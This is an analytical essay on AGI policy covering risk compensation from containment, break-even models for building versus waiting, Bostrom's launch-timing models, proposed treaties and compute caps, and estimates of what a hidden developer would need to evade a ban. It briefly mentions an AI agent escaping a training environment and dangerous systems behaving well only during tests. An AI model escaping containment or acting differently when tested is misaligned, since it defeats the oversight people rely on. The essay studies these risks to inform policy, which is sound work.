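Researchers have studied risk compensation for decades in other fields, especially driving. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that seat belts encourage reckless driving because they make a crash less likely to harm the driver. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he explains that America's 1966 safety rules seemed to have caused more accidents but made each less harmful, leaving the number of drivers killed unchanged. He now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says critics accept that people respond to safety devices but disagree about how much.

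Later studies mostly found a smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) detected some riskier driving, but concluded that the direct benefits of safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) used American data from 1983 to 2019 and found that laws allowing police to stop drivers solely for not wearing a seatbelt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. If belted drivers had become more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. The main estimates showed no such increase, though a few alternative calculations did.

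Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, urge caution about much of this field. They cite crash tests in which belts reduced the risk of a fatal accident by 45%, but note that such tests cannot show how belts change driving. Police records have a different flaw, because they include only drivers who crashed. Maheshri and Winston are less critical of studies that compare whole states, as Anderson and colleagues did.

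A seat belt law changes the habits of only some drivers, so the gap between 45% and 5–9% is not in itself evidence of reckless driving. If belts cut the risk of death by 45% and a law raised belt use from 50% to 65%, deaths would fall by about 9% even if nobody drove differently. But Maheshri and Winston report that in 2006 they and a colleague found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. Riskier driving can therefore cancel out the benefits of a safety measure completely, even if this is unusual.

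Research on bicycle helmets provides less support for risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the theory, three were mixed, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. Most studies did not measure whether putting on a helmet changed anyone's behaviour, and naturally careful cyclists may be more likely to wear one. But three experiments observed the same cyclists with and without helmets, and none supported the theory.

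Other evidence suggests that people take more risk when they are protected. The World Economic Forum describes a virtual-reality experiment in which roofers took 55% more risk when they wore full safety equipment. If the equipment cut the harm from each risk by 45%, they would still be safer overall. They would have to take about 82% more risk to cancel its benefit. For AGI teams as for roofers, a safeguard's benefit disappears when risk-taking rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its original level, where *s* is the fraction by which the safeguard reduces the harm from each risk.

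In a medical model, the effect of risk compensation depended on who took more risks. *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation* simulated giving preventive drugs to American men who have sex with men. Without any compensation, the drugs prevented a third of expected infections over ten years. That benefit did not shrink when only men who took the drugs fairly reliably took more risks. When men who took them unreliably did so too, infections rose above the level expected without compensation once compensation passed 60% of its maximum. The parallel for AI is a team that becomes less careful because it has containment software, yet does not use the software properly.

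### What would have to be true of AI developers

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, which identified four factors that influence risk compensation: whether people notice the safety measure, how much they think it protects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. AI developers seem more likely than drivers to compensate, judging by most of these factors. They install the barriers themselves, stand to gain a great deal from building AGI, and choose what to build next. How much they trust the barriers probably varies between companies.

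The comparison with drivers is imperfect because drivers suffer much of the harm from their own crashes, whereas an AGI disaster would fall mostly on other people. A developer who cares little about outsiders already had little reason to hold back, so barriers do little to make that developer less careful. Most of the road studies also concern people who were going to drive anyway, while the many-teams formula concerns people who start something they would otherwise have avoided. Maheshri and Winston mention a closer case, a driver who decides to go out in a snowstorm because a seat belt makes the trip feel safe.

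Containment can encourage more dangerous development than it protects against only if some teams are holding back because they doubt they could contain an AGI, and enough of them would change their minds. The leading companies do not fit this description well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competing AI companies largely seem to take a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach to catastrophic risk. If a company already has an 80% chance of building AGI before anyone can make it safe, encouragement can raise that chance only to 100%. Containment would then be worthwhile if it worked more than 20% of the time.

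Pressure from rivals may give such companies a stronger reason to take risks than confidence in containment does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers competed in a simplified race to develop AI, and falling behind drove them towards unsafe choices. If companies take risks because of this pressure, withholding advice about containment will not make them careful.

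The danger is greater with people who are still undecided, such as a government considering whether to permit AGI or investors considering whether to fund it. They may know much less than engineers about how often barriers fail, and a reassuring account of containment could lead them to approve projects they would otherwise have refused. No study has measured the size of this effect.

The effect of containment also depends on how developers come to use it. Free containment software and reassuring advice make building AGI seem less dangerous without making it more expensive. A rule requiring heavy containment could discourage some projects by raising costs and making the finished system less useful. It could therefore raise both *a* and *s* if developers obeyed it.

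This objection is fairly weak against the conditional claim if supporters direct their advice at projects already under way and are honest about how often barriers fail. It is stronger against the building claim, because a team that follows that claim starts building when it might otherwise have waited. Suppose that uncontrolled emergence is unlikely, so that each of ten teams has only a 1% chance of building AGI. Without containment, the total risk of uncontained AGI is just under 10%, and barriers that work half the time reduce it to 5%. If one of the ten then decides to build AGI for certain because it trusts those barriers, the risk rises to 52%, unless its project makes the other nine less dangerous.

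## Weighing contained development against not building

A contained AGI project creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, but it might reduce the danger from other projects, for instance by sharing what it learns about control or by giving rivals less reason to continue. It might also bring benefits large enough to justify some extra risk. Building is justified only if at least one of these arguments holds.

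### How much risk a project can add

The model below is an original illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose a careful team is deciding whether to build AGI in containment. Let *Q* be the chance that other people's AGI causes a catastrophe if the team abstains, and let *c* be the chance that the team's project causes one. Let *f*, the displacement, be the fraction of *Q* that the project removes.

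If the team abstains, the total risk is *Q*. If it builds, the risk from other people falls to (1 − *f*)*Q*, but the project adds its own risk, *c*. Treating these dangers as independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *f*)*Q*). Building lowers the total risk only if this is greater than the chance of avoiding catastrophe by abstaining:

(1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *f*)*Q*) > 1 − *Q*.

Dividing both sides by 1 − (1 − *f*)*Q* and rearranging gives

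*c* < *fQ* / (1 − (1 − *f*)*Q*).

Suppose half of all uncontained AGIs would cause a catastrophe. If uncontrolled emergence is 80% likely, *Q* is 0.4. A project that halves this risk (*f* = 0.5) lowers the total risk as long as its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below 25%. Containment then has to prevent only half of the catastrophes the project would cause without it.

If uncontrolled emergence is only 5% likely, *Q* is 0.025 and the limit on *c* drops to about 1.3%, so containment has to prevent more than 97% of the catastrophes. If the project does nothing to reduce the danger from other people (*f* = 0), the limit is zero whatever *Q* is, so there is no reason to build AGI first even if rivals are almost certain to build it.

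This table gives the highest *c* at which building still lowers the total risk:

| Risk from others (*Q*) | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 6.3% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.025 | 0 | 0.26% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

The limit never exceeds *Q*, because a project cannot remove more risk than there is. In the earlier example, ten teams each have a 1% chance of building AGI, and barriers fail half the time. Nine of the teams together pose a risk of about 4.4%. If the tenth decides to build AGI for certain, its own risk is 50%, so it makes the world more dangerous even if it removes all the risk from the other nine.

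Displacement can also be negative. If a project leaks its methods or scares its rivals into hurrying, it increases the risk from other people, and no value of *c* is low enough.

The 2014 essay predicted that experiments on weak AGI would teach researchers how to make stronger systems safe. In this model, that knowledge counts as displacement if it makes other people's AGI safer, so it is least valuable for safety when nobody else is likely to build AGI.

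Someone who is unsure about *Q* can average the plausible values, provided that *f* is the same for all of them. For example, a person might see a 90% chance that *Q* is practically zero and a 10% chance that it is 0.4. The average is 0.04, which allows a *c* of about 2% when *f* is 0.5. Doubt about whether uncontrolled emergence is unlikely therefore gives the safety argument only a little force.

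### When the benefits have to carry the case

Suppose now that *Q* is zero, so building AGI can only add risk. Let *B* be the gain if the project succeeds and *L* the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both compared with not building. The expected gain is (1 − *c*)*B* and the expected loss is *cL*. Building pays if

*c* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

This test compares a contained project with no project, whereas the earlier test for precautions compared it with an uncontained one. The highest acceptable risk of loss is 50% if the loss would equal the gain, and 10% if the loss would be nine times the gain.

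In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building AGI to a patient with a fatal heart condition considering a risky operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some opponents of AGI make. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases, reverse ageing, and help to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. People who choose not to build it give up these benefits and remain exposed to every other threat.

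In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That rate, about 0.07% a year, gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

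Under these assumptions, the gain from success is 1,400 − 40 = 1,360 years, and the loss from a catastrophe that kills everyone is 40 years. The break-even limit on *c* is therefore 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the gain would be 20 years and the limit would be 20/60, or 33%. That limit would rise to 67% if life after AGI were also twice as good.

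Bostrom labels these limits "acceptable AI-risk" in his tables. When a reader objected, he replied that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be highly misleading, because the model shows only that average life expectancy would rise. He notes elsewhere in the paper that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

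The patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. His formula for the best launch date implies that they should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast the risk is falling. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. A higher starting risk makes the wait longer but does not change that figure. The delays in this table come from the paper:

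| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, so people who accept the model's assumptions should launch even at a risk of 50%. When safety research is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest delays come when research moves at a moderate pace or when the starting risk is extremely high.

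However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model assumes 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are young enough to survive the next decade. If *m*₀ were 0.8%, the best time to launch would be when the risk reached about 6%. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, that would take about 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay is probably somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it is still much longer than eight months.

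Other assumptions also change the best delay. For the same starting risk and rate of progress, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It drops to zero if life after AGI is also twice as good, and rises again to 1.1 years if extra years matter less to people who already have many. Bostrom regards these as modest changes to a stable pattern. But for someone choosing between building AGI now and in ten years, a different death rate alone can reverse the answer.

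### A pause before full deployment

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between its creation and its full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can study the real system in a constrained environment and use its abilities in their work. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that.

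The best pause is therefore usually short. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about nine months, and if it starts at 50%, about 16 months. In some examples it is even better to reach AGI sooner than people otherwise would, so that the rapid research can begin earlier. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then proceed slowly.

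This is a version of the building claim, since the pause is a period of contained development. It also depends on containment holding, because the main calculation places the danger from AGI at launch. OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that AI systems can do harm while developers are still testing them. In Bostrom's example, the first three or four months of a pause would cut a 20% risk to about 14%. A roughly 7% chance that the system escaped and caused a catastrophe during those months would cancel that gain. He does consider a world where the death rate doubles once AGI exists, in which the best pauses are shorter.

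Tests can help developers decide when to end the pause. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 30% of the time. In one example, these tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In other examples, good results let developers launch sooner. The tests would be less useful if dangerous systems could recognise them and behave well during them.

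A late pause is also hard to time. Clark writes in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 445*, that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, where reaching too early or too late does great harm. Bostrom accepts that pausing too early could discredit later pauses. He adds that a poorly designed pause could increase the danger, for example by exempting military projects, or by letting hardware improve so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

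### An earlier model that counts survival

In an earlier model that Bostrom summarises, the goal is to maximise humanity's chance of survival rather than its years of life. Each year that humanity waits, it faces a background risk from threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, which a safe superintelligence would remove. Under this model, humanity should wait as long as another year of safety research lowers the risk of deployment by more than that year's background risk.

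Suppose that research cuts the risk from deployment by a tenth each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. When the risk from deployment is 1%, another year of research lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which only offsets the background risk. Humanity should therefore deploy once the risk falls to about 1%, compared with 19% in the model that counts years of life.

A government that fears a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would do the same calculation for its own survival, and would be willing to deploy at a risk of up to about 9%. Safety research that reduced the risk from 15% to 5% could then make matters worse by persuading this government to deploy when the rest of humanity would be better off waiting. This is another form of risk compensation, and it can happen even if no one is overconfident about the barriers.

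The model also implies that humanity should eventually deploy superintelligence, however dangerous it is, unless the background risk falls towards zero, because any constant yearly risk makes extinction certain in the end. This supports building AGI at some point, but it does not support building it soon. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving another century without AGI.

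### People who do not exist yet

Most of Bostrom's critics begin by objecting that he counts only people alive today. If everyone dies, the loss also includes everyone who would have lived later. A loss 1,000 times the gain would cut the limit on *c* from 97% to about 0.1%. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends developing AI slowly until the risk to humanity's existence is negligible, for example less than 0.001% per century. A limit that low would be justified for a single project only if the loss from a catastrophe were about 100,000 times the gain from success.

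The best delay also becomes much longer if people give future generations a little weight. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. People alive today would still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

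Readers disagreed about whether people care that much about future generations. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a study whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the current population and often leave debts to the next generation. This evidence suggests that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but they could still be willing to give up a tenth of a very long life.

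The same reader who cited nuclear waste argued that Bostrom's reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. The simple model supports this claim. Suppose an alchemist in a medieval kingdom, where people have 40 years left on average, offers an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone on Earth. The elixir offers 70 expected years, so drinking it is the better choice under the model, even though most people alive today would be glad that nobody took that gamble.

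Counting future people does not always favour caution, because if success would allow many more people to live, it increases the value of success as well as the loss from extinction. Techno-optimists sometimes argue that humanity loses a galaxy it could have settled with each year of delay. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* responds that humanity could lose the whole cosmos through extinction. This is a strong argument against hurrying, because a delay gives up only a small part of the future. It is a weaker argument for never building AGI, since a permanent ban would give up whatever only AGI could provide.

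### The great downside dilemma

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute treats the decision about AGI as one case of a great downside dilemma. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) defines this as a situation in which civilisation must decide whether to take a risk that could greatly improve human life or destroy civilisation. How attractive such a gamble looks depends on how bad life is without it. Most people would refuse to play Russian roulette for a million dollars, but someone who was poor and seriously ill might accept.

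Baum counts the first atomic bomb test as an early example. Physicists calculated that the test would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere, but still called further work "highly desirable". The United States was fighting a desperate world war and went ahead.

Baum imagines an AGI with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population without making anyone's life worse. Launching it would leave the expected population unchanged. At 51% to 49% in favour of success, launching would raise the expected population. If success multiplied the population by 1,000, launching would break even at a 99.9% chance of extinction. Baum uses these cases to raise questions that people need to answer before they decide, and does not recommend accepting such bets. One reasonable answer is that expected population is a poor guide to what matters.

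He also considers a case in which AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from other causes without it. If AGI would remove those other threats, launching it improves the odds of survival. The argument would fail if people could reduce the 60% another way, such as by getting rid of nuclear weapons.

Baum therefore suggests reducing the risk from AGI by improving ordinary life. People who are safer and less poor have more to lose and less to gain from AGI, so *L* rises and *B* falls. Bostrom likewise writes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people should, and that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier. Their need is a good reason to speed up medicine and relieve poverty, whatever people decide about AGI.

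Physicists have faced a milder version of the problem with particle accelerators. Like AGI when *Q* is near zero, accelerators pose a risk that people can avoid by not building them. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine that some people feared might destroy the Earth. The paper accepts that a fair assessment must count the benefits of the experiments, including a small chance of a discovery that greatly improves future lives. But it argues that one published upper limit on the risk would be unacceptably high even after counting those benefits, and that stricter standards might delay or rule out some interesting experiments.

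### Who decides, and who benefits

A patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life, whereas an AGI developer risks everyone's. The mathematician Olle Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with the example of a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse.

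The break-even formula also rules out the jump. If the passengers have 40 years left, saving five minutes justifies a risk of only about 1 in 4 million. The example therefore leaves open whether consent matters when the benefits are much larger. A clearer test would be a driver who believed jumping would save the passengers' lives but did not ask them.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that consent would matter there too. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, and suggests this may be asking too much. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and calls Bostrom's silence on the subject shockingly elitist. He also expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey to support this, so developers who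 doubt it would have to ask people themselves.

In reply to a similar objection from another reader, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision, but someone else can still analyse the choice to help them. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not give a developer permission to act on the result.

Averaging can also obscure how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could equally stand for the expected fraction of people killed. A reader pointed out that the simple model would then justify killing about 97% of humanity so that the rest could live 1,400 years. The reader thought this horrible, but better than the same chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that selecting people to kill might be worse than allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes.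 Both are good reasons to reject the killing, but neither explains why a 97% chance of killing everyone would be better.

Even after a successful launch, the benefits might not reach everyone. If one person in ten received the longer life and the others still had 40 years, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit on *c* would drop from 97% to 77%. If only 3,000 billionaires received it, the limit would be about 1 in 80,000. Another reader worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI, which would make *L* larger than the 40 years in the model.

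Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on his numbers. He counts only existing people, but claims only that this perspective may be part of the correct moral view. He sets aside an analysis that includes future generations, perhaps for later work, and writes that his models do not on their own support any particular policy. Häggström objects that these caveats let Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion and disown it when challenged. This seems harsh, given how openly the paper limits its scope, but Häggström is right that a politician could easily remember the surgery comparison without the caveats.

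### Getting the benefits another way

The simple model also assumes that AGI is the only route to a much longer life. Readers suggested several others, including medical research, human researchers with enhanced intelligence, and cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. One reader criticised Bostrom for modelling safety research in great detail but never estimating the chance that ordinary medicine would reach the same goal.

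If people alive today had a 50% chance of reaching 1,400 years through medicine developed without AGI, not building AGI would be worth 720 expected years, and the limit on *c* would fall from 97% to 49%. If the chance were 90%, the limit would be about 10%. Nobody has shown that the chance is close to 90%, and Bostrom thinks progress against ageing has been slow so far. But the estimate that AGI would give people 1,400 years is just as speculative.

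Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. In one version of his model, the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI becomes possible, whether or not anyone deploys it. For a system with an 80% initial risk, the best pause lengthens from about six years to 18. He is less hopeful about cryonics because very few people have signed up, even though the technology may already work. He also suggests that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research.

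If it can, a capability ceiling could preserve some of the benefits while avoiding much of the danger. Another reader argued that AI tools could bring ambitious improvements in medicine and government without the independence and breadth that people usually associate with AGI. *B* would then include only what AGI adds to what weaker AI can do. Suppose weaker AI raised life expectancy from 40 to 100 years. If AGI still offered 1,400 years, the 97% limit would fall only to 93%, but if AGI offered 120, it would fall to 17%.

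The strongest case for not building is therefore a case for waiting. If rivals are unlikely to build AGI, a team that holds back can start later, when containment is better and weaker AI has shown how much it can do for medicine. About 62 million people die each year, and AGI might have saved some of those who die during the wait. Even if it could have saved them all, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile, counting only people alive today, if it lowered the risk of killing everyone by more than about 8 percentage points. A team that wants to start now has to argue that ten more years of research would lower the risk by less than that.

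## Prevention and the developers who would evade it

A careful team that waits gains little if someone else builds AGI in the meantime. Prevention therefore needs rules that cover every developer near the threshold, and a way to deal with anyone who breaks them. Governments can bargain with one another, but a rogue developer has made no agreement and will try to stay hidden. Supporters of building AGI often argue that if someone will evade any ban, careful people should build it first.

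### Giving up AGI, pausing it or setting a limit

Permanent abandonment means nobody ever builds AGI. A moratorium forbids AGI until developers meet stated conditions, such as showing that they can control it. Either is a capability ceiling if it leaves weaker AI legal, though governments could also set a ceiling above or below AGI.

Abandonment is the oldest of these ideas. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving to rule people, and called for war to the death against them. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed in Wired that people give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Sotala and Yampolskiy judged abandonment unworkable because nobody had ever permanently given up a comparable general-purpose technology.

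That is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a moratorium only has to last until conditions improve. Also, unlike electricity or computers, AGI has no one depending on it yet. People would be giving up a prospect, though companies have already invested heavily in it.

### What current proposals would forbid

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a limit on AI that people could later raise. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would prevent that combination and encourage "Tool AI", which can be very capable but lacks at least one of the three. Developers would have to measure and report the computing they use, and governments would cap how much could be used to train a system and to run it. The cap on running a system would limit how fast it can operate. Developers who combined all three properties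 would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had taken care. Aguirre accepts that humanity may eventually choose to build something more powerful, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, proposes a moratorium that could last for decades. It limits training by FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations used. Developers could freely train models with less than 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not go above 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training it would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving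 cars.

The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other AI chips, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would restrict research that makes training more efficient, and would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, states could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the offending facilities, according to MIRI's 2026 summary of the agreement.

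The researchers suggest several conditions for lifting the moratorium: a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global supervision. The last condition means the moratorium could end in contained development. They admit that in the meantime people would lose some benefits of AI and governments would gain powers they could abuse.

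Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish similar treaty language on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration, since they are not experts in international law. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has wanted a treaty for longer. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems that used more than an agreed amount of computing. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then work for a ban everywhere.

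Politicians have begun to take up the idea. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in the United States and Britain. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, writes that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill, but that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

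A ban on superintelligence could still allow AGI. A company could build a system that matches people at nearly everything and then stop, so someone who accepts the building claim could support such a ban. Scher and colleagues, however, want to halt progress before anyone creates an AGI that can automate AI research, because they think such an AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence.

### Whether a ban would come too early

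Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that the debate about existential risk was premature until researchers had a design that could learn even as well as a cat. If nobody knows how a dangerous system will work, a ban may forbid the wrong things and hold back useful research. LeCun's view is somewhat less convincing now that AI does a growing share of AI research. His doubts about the present approach could still be right.

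A newer objection is that a ban would cover too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that Senator Sanders's bill would forbid. This objection and LeCun's, that the dangerous machine did not exist, both concern the difficulty of defining what to ban. A limit on computing avoids that difficulty only by using a cruder measure, which would forbid some large, harmless models and allow some small, dangerous ones.

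Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so governments should stop well short of them. They also think waiting makes a ban harder to enforce, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. This is a good reason for governments to prepare inspections early, even if they are not yet ready to impose the ban.

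### Ceilings that rely on containment

Some companies propose their own limits, which would combine some prevention with continued development. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to build powerful systems for particular fields and restrict how much they do on their own. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) gives the example of MAI-DxO, a system that outperformed doctors at diagnosing difficult published cases. Suleyman expects such specialised systems to be easier to contain than a general one.

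Suleyman says that if a system kept improving, every laboratory and government would have to contain it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how they would do it. That is an argument for staying below the ceiling. But he also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them to learn, act and be productive, which is hard to describe as a specialised system. Whether his ceiling would hold depends on how strictly Microsoft interpreted it under competitive pressure, a problem he acknowledges.

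In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to set these limits. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

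Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description is fair until someone sets a numerical limit and appoints an inspector. A threshold that companies could not pass without evidence would be a real restriction, and OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. According to Constantin, the company says it suspended work on its strongest models in September, after one of its agents broke out of a training environment.

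Perplexity, the measure OpenAI prefers, would be a weak guard against rogue developers. It misses abilities that come from later training, and nobody can measure the perplexity of a model they have not found. Inspectors can, however, count chips without the developer's help.

### What a rogue developer would need

A rogue developer starting from scratch would need data, skilled staff, chips and electricity. Data is probably the easiest to get, because huge collections of text are free to download. Skilled staff are scarcer. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to research on the most advanced AI.

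Training costs depend mostly on computing and vary enormously. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model on which it based R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That excludes salaries, failed experiments and the price of owning the chips. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and nearly $500 million. Leading companies rarely publish such figures. If the cost of the largest runs kept growing by about 2.4 times a year, the rate Epoch researchers measured for 2016 to 2024, one of the largest runs in 2026 would cost about $1.2 billion.

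Nobody knows how much computing AGI would take, but these two amounts give an idea of what a hidden group could do. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, and costs what it did in 2025.

| H100s | Cost of chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | About 20 kW | 5 years | 2,500 years |
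| 1,000 | $31 million | 1–1.3 MW | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 10–13 MW | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 100–130 MW | 7 hours | 5 months |

MIRI's draft would allow at most 16 chips outside monitored buildings, and a group with that many would need five years to reach the limit on training. A rich criminal might hide 1,000 chips but could not repeat Grok 4's training in a lifetime. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American national project could spend about $230 billion a year on hardware and assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Evidence that a government could build AGI in secret is therefore very weak evidence that a rogue developer could.

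### How fast the cost falls

These comparisons favour the inspectors only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, 10,000 chips that would take four years to repeat Grok 4's training with 2025 methods would take about five months after two years of progress. A thousand chips would take about six months after four years of progress.

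Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 according to the same estimate, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Magic claims to have matched a leading open model's pretraining with a fiftieth of the computing, which would equal about three and a half years of progress if true. A sudden reduction of this size could let groups that inspectors had thought too small to matter develop a forbidden ability.

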